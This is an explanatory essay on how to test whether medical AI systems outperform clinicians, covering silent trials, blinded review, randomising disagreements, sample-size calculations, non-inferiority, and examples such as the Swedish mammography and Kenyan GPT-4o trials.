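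A silent run can reveal failures that a test on past records missed. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on past images but 0.50, no better than guessing, in the silent run, where it classed every kidney as needing surgery. Much of the problem was that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images raised the AUROC to about 0.85. Because the team had used those patients to repair the model, they ran a second silent trial on new patients, where the AUROC was about 0.91.

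Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery, so the AUROC measures how well the model predicted the surgeons' decisions but still doesn't show that the model chose well.

When a model predicts an event that doctors don't control, a good result in a silent run therefore shows only that its predictions remain accurate on new patients. For a model that recommends treatments, a good result shows only that the advice arrives in time and works with current data, and how closely it agrees with the surgeons. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such studies published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures such as AUROC, but far fewer checked the model's output against what was actually wrong with the patient.

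Even this step is uncommon for referrals. *Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis* (Lim Fung, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) covered ten studies of language software that sorts referrals to specialists, and only two included patients prospectively. Some researchers who reviewed silent trials want them to be mandatory, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

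Silent runs can also raise an ethical problem. *Transforming sepsis management* points out that withholding potentially useful predictions complicates consent. A hospital could agree in advance to alert clinicians if the model flags an immediate danger, such as a recorded allergy to a planned drug, and then leave that patient out of the comparison.

### Blinded review of the disagreements

If the model and the surgeon differ in 20% of cases, a silent run of 1,000 referrals produces 200 disagreements. Independent specialists can then compare the two recommendations for each of these patients, written in the same short format and shown in random order.

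The reviewers also need to know what the surgeon noticed, such as frailty. But a surgeon's usual note would reveal the decision, so the hospital should ask surgeons to record their examination findings separately, before they decide. The scoring should also count needless treatment as a mistake. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) warns that scoring schemes which mainly penalise omissions favour models that list every possible test. It cites a prospective clinic study in which clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective than an AI system's.

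*Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* (Streiffer, Press and colleagues, 2026) reports a blinded review of a model trained purely to imitate clinicians. The model, a neural network, learned from about 509,000 visits by people aged 65 or over to one US health system to predict which diagnoses the clinician would record and which tests and referrals they would order. Ten clinicians then reviewed 799 later visits from the same records. For each visit, they saw a list from the model, from a version fine-tuned on 25 clinicians whom colleagues considered good diagnosticians, or from the clinician who had seen the patient. Without knowing the list's source, they marked every item they disagreed with or thought was missing.

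Reviewers had on average 0.31 more objections per visit to the model's list of diagnoses than to the clinician's (90% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.53). Streiffer and colleagues had decided in advance to call the two equivalent if they differed by less than one objection, so the model passed. But the interval excludes zero, which suggests that the clinicians were slightly better. On orders, the model drew 1.3 more objections and failed. Learning from the recommended clinicians didn't help. Pooling half a million visits therefore produced a model that imitated clinicians fairly well, but reviewers didn't prefer its lists to theirs.

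If reviewers prefer the model, the study shows that specialists who know the surgeon's findings would more often choose the model's option. It can't show that patients would do better, because the reviewers may share the surgeons' mistaken beliefs.

### Deciding what to randomise

Randomisation removes that dependence on expert opinion. If researchers randomly assign patients to follow the model's advice or not, the two groups will on average be equally frail, even if nobody recorded frailty. A difference in their health a year later is then evidence of the advice's effect.

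What the evidence supports depends on what the two groups receive.

| One group | Other group | Claim supported if the first group does better |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment follows the model | Surgeon decides alone | The model decides better than the surgeon |
| Surgeon sees the advice, then decides | Surgeon decides alone | Surgeons decide better with the model than without it |
| Surgeon sees the advice, then decides | Treatment follows the model | Surgeons improve on the model's advice |

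Most trials of language models compare physicians who have a model with physicians who don't. A good model can fail to improve physicians' decisions if they ignore its advice, and a mediocre model can improve them if physicians use it only to catch slips. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% with a language model and 74% without one. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials in which physicians scored higher with a model than without one, but didn't reliably beat the model alone.

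Doctors may also accept bad advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a model's help raised the accuracy of 46 doctors from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the doctors judged that a cited source supported the model's answer, they adopted its correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34%, but resisted its wrong advice 35% of the time, down from 92%.

Researchers must also choose whether to randomise patients, clinicians or hospitals. Randomising patients needs the fewest people. But a surgeon who sees the model's advice for one patient may apply the lesson to the next, who was supposed to receive ordinary care. This makes the groups more alike and hides some of the model's effect.

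Randomising clinicians reduces the problem, and a positive result then supports giving the tool to clinicians. The cost is a larger sample, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. If each clinician treats m patients and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, the sample has to grow by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With 90 patients per clinician and a correlation of only 0.0056, the factor is about 1.5, so 90 patients provide as much information as 60 independent ones.

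Randomising hospitals measures the effects of adopting the model, including those on waiting lists and on how colleagues work together. However, a trial with only six hospitals could by chance put the best three in the same group.

### Randomising only the disagreements

When the model and the surgeon agree, the patient receives the same treatment in either group. Those patients tell researchers nothing about who decides better. A more efficient trial would work like this:

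1. The model's advice is in the file before the surgeon sees the patient.
2. The surgeon examines the patient and records a choice, the reasons for it and how confident they are.
3. If the choices match, treatment goes ahead.
4. If they differ and the patient consents, chance decides which one the patient receives.
5. Researchers compare the two groups' health after a year.

Suppose the choices differ for 20% of patients, and following the model raises the rate of good outcomes among them from 70% to 75%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the number of patients needed in each group is

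n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. This gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1875)/0.0025, or about 1,250. The trial needs 2,500 disagreements, so it has to screen about 12,500 patients.

If researchers randomised everyone instead, four out of five patients would dilute the effect. Assuming 70% of all patients have good outcomes under the surgeons, the model would raise that to only 71%.

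| | Disagreements only | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcomes, surgeon and model | 70% and 75% | 70% and 71% |
| Patients in each group | 1,250 | 32,600 |
| Patients randomised | 2,500 | 65,000 |
| Patients screened | 12,500 | 65,000 |

A silent run can supply the disagreement rate for this calculation, and a simulation can check the full plan before anyone enrols.

In the version of the frailty example where surgeons notice half of the frail patients and no scans mislead them, the analysis of past records put the model 3.0 points ahead, although it was really 2.4 points behind. A trial of the cases where the model and the surgeons disagree would correct this error. The model recommends surgery for everyone, so these cases are the 22% of patients for whom the surgeons would wait. In the trial, 46% of them would have a good year after surgery and 57% after waiting. Multiplying this 11-point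 gap by 22% gives the correct 2.4 points, and the trial would need only about 650 disagreements to detect the gap.

But that result depends on surgeons letting their patients take part. Suppose they refuse whenever they have noticed frailty, because they are sure surgery would be wrong. Most of the remaining disagreements would then be slips by surgeons who meant to operate. Among these patients, 71% would do well after surgery and 52% after waiting, so the model's recommendations would do better by 19 points. The result would be accurate for the patients in the trial but badly misleading about the department. Researchers therefore need to record every refusal, the surgeon's reason and the patient's outcome.

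If surgeons operate too readily, a model may also beat them just by recommending waiting more often, without being good at choosing who should wait. Researchers should report the cases where only the model recommended waiting separately from those where only the surgeon did, and check whether a simple rule, such as having everyone under 60 wait, would have done as well.

### Superiority, non-inferiority and the mammography trial

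Showing that a model outperforms experts requires a superiority trial, which succeeds only if the whole confidence interval for the difference favours the model. Ay and colleagues used a weaker standard, non-inferiority, which makes sense when the model has another advantage, such as saving specialists' time.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of this kind that randomised almost 106,000 women. For half of them, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. For the others, an AI system scored each mammogram's risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The system also marked suspicious areas, according to Lund University.

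| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are cancers that a screening missed and that doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. They provide a check that doesn't depend on radiologists' judgment, because a missed tumour can grow and cause symptoms whatever the radiologist thought of the mammogram.

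Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of that number and the interval cancers, so every extra cancer found at screening raises it. The published rates imply roughly 340 cancers found at screening with AI and 260 without it, and some of the extra ones may have been growing too slowly ever to cause harm. Even with equal numbers of interval cancers in both groups, sensitivity in the AI group would still have been about 78%. A fall in interval cancers is stronger evidence that the extra detections matter.

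The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could be due to chance. The upper limit was just within the trial's non-inferiority margin of 20% more, so the AI group met the criterion for non-inferiority. A trial would need about 590,000 women in each group to have 80% power to detect a real difference of this size.

The trial supports using the AI system in this way, since the system helped find more cancers at screening and reduced the radiologists' workload. It doesn't show that AI reads mammograms better than radiologists, because radiologists read mammograms in both groups. The trial did use a strong comparator, the two readers Swedish women normally get, whereas many studies compare a model with one doctor working alone.

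Dilution has the opposite effect in a non-inferiority trial, where it makes a bad model more likely to pass. Suppose the surgical model lowers good outcomes from 70% to 65% among the 20% of patients it would treat differently. Across all patients, the loss is only one percentage point. A trial with 10,000 patients per group would typically give a confidence interval from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 0.3, so the model would pass with a margin of three points. Researchers should therefore set the margin for the patients the model would treat differently. A bad model would also pass easily if surgeons mostly ignored it.

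### Trials of language models with patients' outcomes

The best test so far of a language model's effect on patients comes from Kenya. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. About half used the normal electronic record. The rest used a version in which OpenAI's GPT-4o checked their notes and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice they could ignore.

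The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, a need for emergency care, a missed diagnosis or death. Family doctors decided which events counted, without knowing which group each patient was in. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%).

After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the direction of the result reversed. The odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The 16 clinics had contributed patients unevenly to the two groups, which may explain the reversal. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. Such imbalances can arise when researchers randomise about a hundred clinicians rather than thousands of patients.

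The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failures, but not a smaller benefit. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. They found no sign that the tool caused serious harm. But only 31 patients in the analysis died or went into hospital, and the researchers had set no non-inferiority margin for safety. Detecting a modest difference in events this rare could take more than 100,000 patients.

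However, when expert reviewers assessed the notes from a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that the notes contained an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher with AI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study of a similar tool in the same clinics, covered 39,849 visits and also found no significant difference in the outcomes patients reported. Decisions that reviewers rate more highly don't always lead to a measurable difference in health, which is a reason for caution about every study that relies on reviewers.

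The Kenyan trial tested clinicians with a model, not the model alone, and the clinicians often departed from the model's advice. Reviewers examined 1,000 cases in which the model had given a red signal and rated its advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% and ignored it in 23.2%. Following the model more often might have helped patients, but it could also have passed on more of its mistakes. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024 and found actively harmful advice in 115. In 67 of those, the advice reached the clinician's final notes.

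Low use weakened another large trial, *Directional AI Advice* (2026), which covered more than 10,000 visits to a Chinese public hospital. Researchers offered some patients a chatbot before their appointments, but only 17% of them used it. Comparing everyone offered the chatbot with everyone else would therefore show only about a sixth of any effect on users. Patients offered it were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return within two weeks, a difference that chance could explain, and there was no evidence of worse short-term outcomes.

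Neither trial tested a model trained to imitate the clinicians it was compared with, so even a clear benefit in Kenya wouldn't have shown that a model can outperform the experts it learned from. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

Positive results are common in trials of medical AI more generally. Han, Acosta and colleagues found in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* that 70 of 86 trials reported success on their main measure. But many of these trials tested image-reading systems, and success on the main measure may not mean better health. Only five of the 11 studies in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* reported any patient outcomes.

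### Planning for differences between patients

Checking whether the model harms a particular group takes many more patients than testing its average effect. If half of the patients in the trial have heart disease, the difference between the model's effects on patients with and without it has twice the standard error of the overall effect. Detecting a five-point difference would therefore take about four times as many patients as detecting a five-point overall effect, or 10,000 disagreements instead of 2,500.

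Researchers should choose a few patient groups in advance, based on how the model might fail. They can also use the trial to record information that the letters omit. For example, if surgeons rate every patient's frailty before seeing the model's choice, researchers can check whether the model does worse for frail patients.

A trial of a different kind of AI shows why the choice of groups matters. The system read heart tracings and warned doctors about patients at high risk of death. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, the trial randomised 15,965 hospital patients. Within 90 days, 3.6% of those in the AI group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others. The researchers had planned to examine the high-risk patients separately, and most of the benefit was among them. Their death rate was about 31% lower in the AI group. We would expect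 this if the warnings worked, because doctors received no warnings about the other patients.

A striking result in one subgroup is weaker evidence when nobody has tested whether it differs from the results in other groups. In the mammography trial, AI raised sensitivity by 11.1 points among women with extremely dense breasts (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026), compared with 6.7 points overall. That subgroup had far fewer cancers, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

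### When the treatment can't be undone

A patient wrongly assigned to surgery cannot have the operation undone, but one wrongly assigned to wait can often still have it later. The two kinds of disagreement therefore need different safeguards.

If the surgeon would operate but the model recommends waiting, the trial can compare immediate surgery with a planned delay. Patients in the delayed group would have a review after three months, with written criteria for operating sooner if they got worse. This design is suitable only if a short delay is unlikely to cause lasting damage.

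If the model recommends an operation that the surgeon would not perform, a second surgeon should examine the patient without knowing either opinion. The patient would enter the trial only if the second surgeon considered both options reasonable. This protects patients from obvious errors but limits what the trial can show. If patients treated on the model's advice did better, that would show the advice is better in cases where a second surgeon finds both options reasonable. It would not show that a hospital could follow the model without supervision. Patients in both groups need the same second examination, since the examination itself may improve care.

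Surgeons will often be confident in their choice, which raises the question of whether randomising is ethical. The usual justification is equipoise, meaning uncertainty among experts about which option is better. One surgeon's confidence doesn't rule this out if equally qualified colleagues would choose differently. A hospital could show each disputed case to several other surgeons and randomise only when they disagree. The patient also has to hear both recommendations and the reasons for them, and remain free to choose.

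This rule excludes the cases in which every surgeon agrees and the model doesn't. Some of those disagreements will be errors by the model, but others could be errors that all the surgeons share. Researchers would need other grounds for doubt before randomising these patients, such as earlier trials that contradict accepted practice. PRODIGE 7 shows that doctors can test a treatment they already use if enough of them are prepared to question it.

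Some decisions should be left out of such a trial. It would be unethical to withdraw life support from a patient because they had been randomly assigned to a model's advice. A safer trial would compare the usual observation period with a longer one for patients whose outlook is uncertain. It would also show how many late recoveries doctors currently miss.

An independent board should be able to stop the trial if patients are coming to harm. In Kenya, such a board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients. The rules for stopping need to be fixed in advance, because repeated checks produce false alarms. If researchers test for a difference at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points, they have about a 14% chance of finding one when none exists. The board can reasonably stop for harm on weaker evidence than for benefit, but it should say beforehand how much weaker.

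Slow outcomes limit what stopping rules can do. If 100 patients join each month and the outcome is health after a year, 1,200 will have joined before the first result arrives. The board therefore needs early warning signs, such as complications within 30 days. The trial could also enrol a small group first and pause before expanding.

Follow-up must also be long enough to compare both options fairly. At three months, patients who had surgery may still be recovering, which makes waiting look better. At one year, a patient who waited three months before surgery has had less time to recover than one who had it at once. Some damage from surgery or delay may take years to appear. Researchers should count time from randomisation in both groups and keep following patients after the main result.

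### Utah's prescribing pilot

A staged introduction can limit harm, but without a control group it doesn't test whether a system outperforms experts. On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, *Becker's Hospital Review*, October 2026). The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

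The pilot moves from what *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* calls a "human in the loop", who reviews each output before anyone acts on it, to a "human on the loop", who oversees the system after it has acted. This is a sensible way to look for frequent or obvious mistakes, but it is less informative about rare ones. If physicians found no serious problem in 500 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

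The physicians' approval rate also measures agreement, and probably overstates it, because they see the system's choice before they judge it. A physician might approve a cream they would not have chosen.

Even excellent results for patients wouldn't show that the system prescribes better than doctors. Acne can improve by itself, and people who choose an automated service may have milder acne than those who see a doctor. If 80% of patients had clearer skin after three months, nobody could say whether the figure would have been 70% or 90% if doctors had treated them.

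Utah could compare the system with physicians by randomly assigning willing patients to one or the other, with both choosing from the same list of treatments. Dermatologists could then grade photographs taken before treatment and three months later, without knowing whether the system or a physician had chosen the treatment. Such a trial would be relatively easy because the treatments are low-risk and patients can stop using them.
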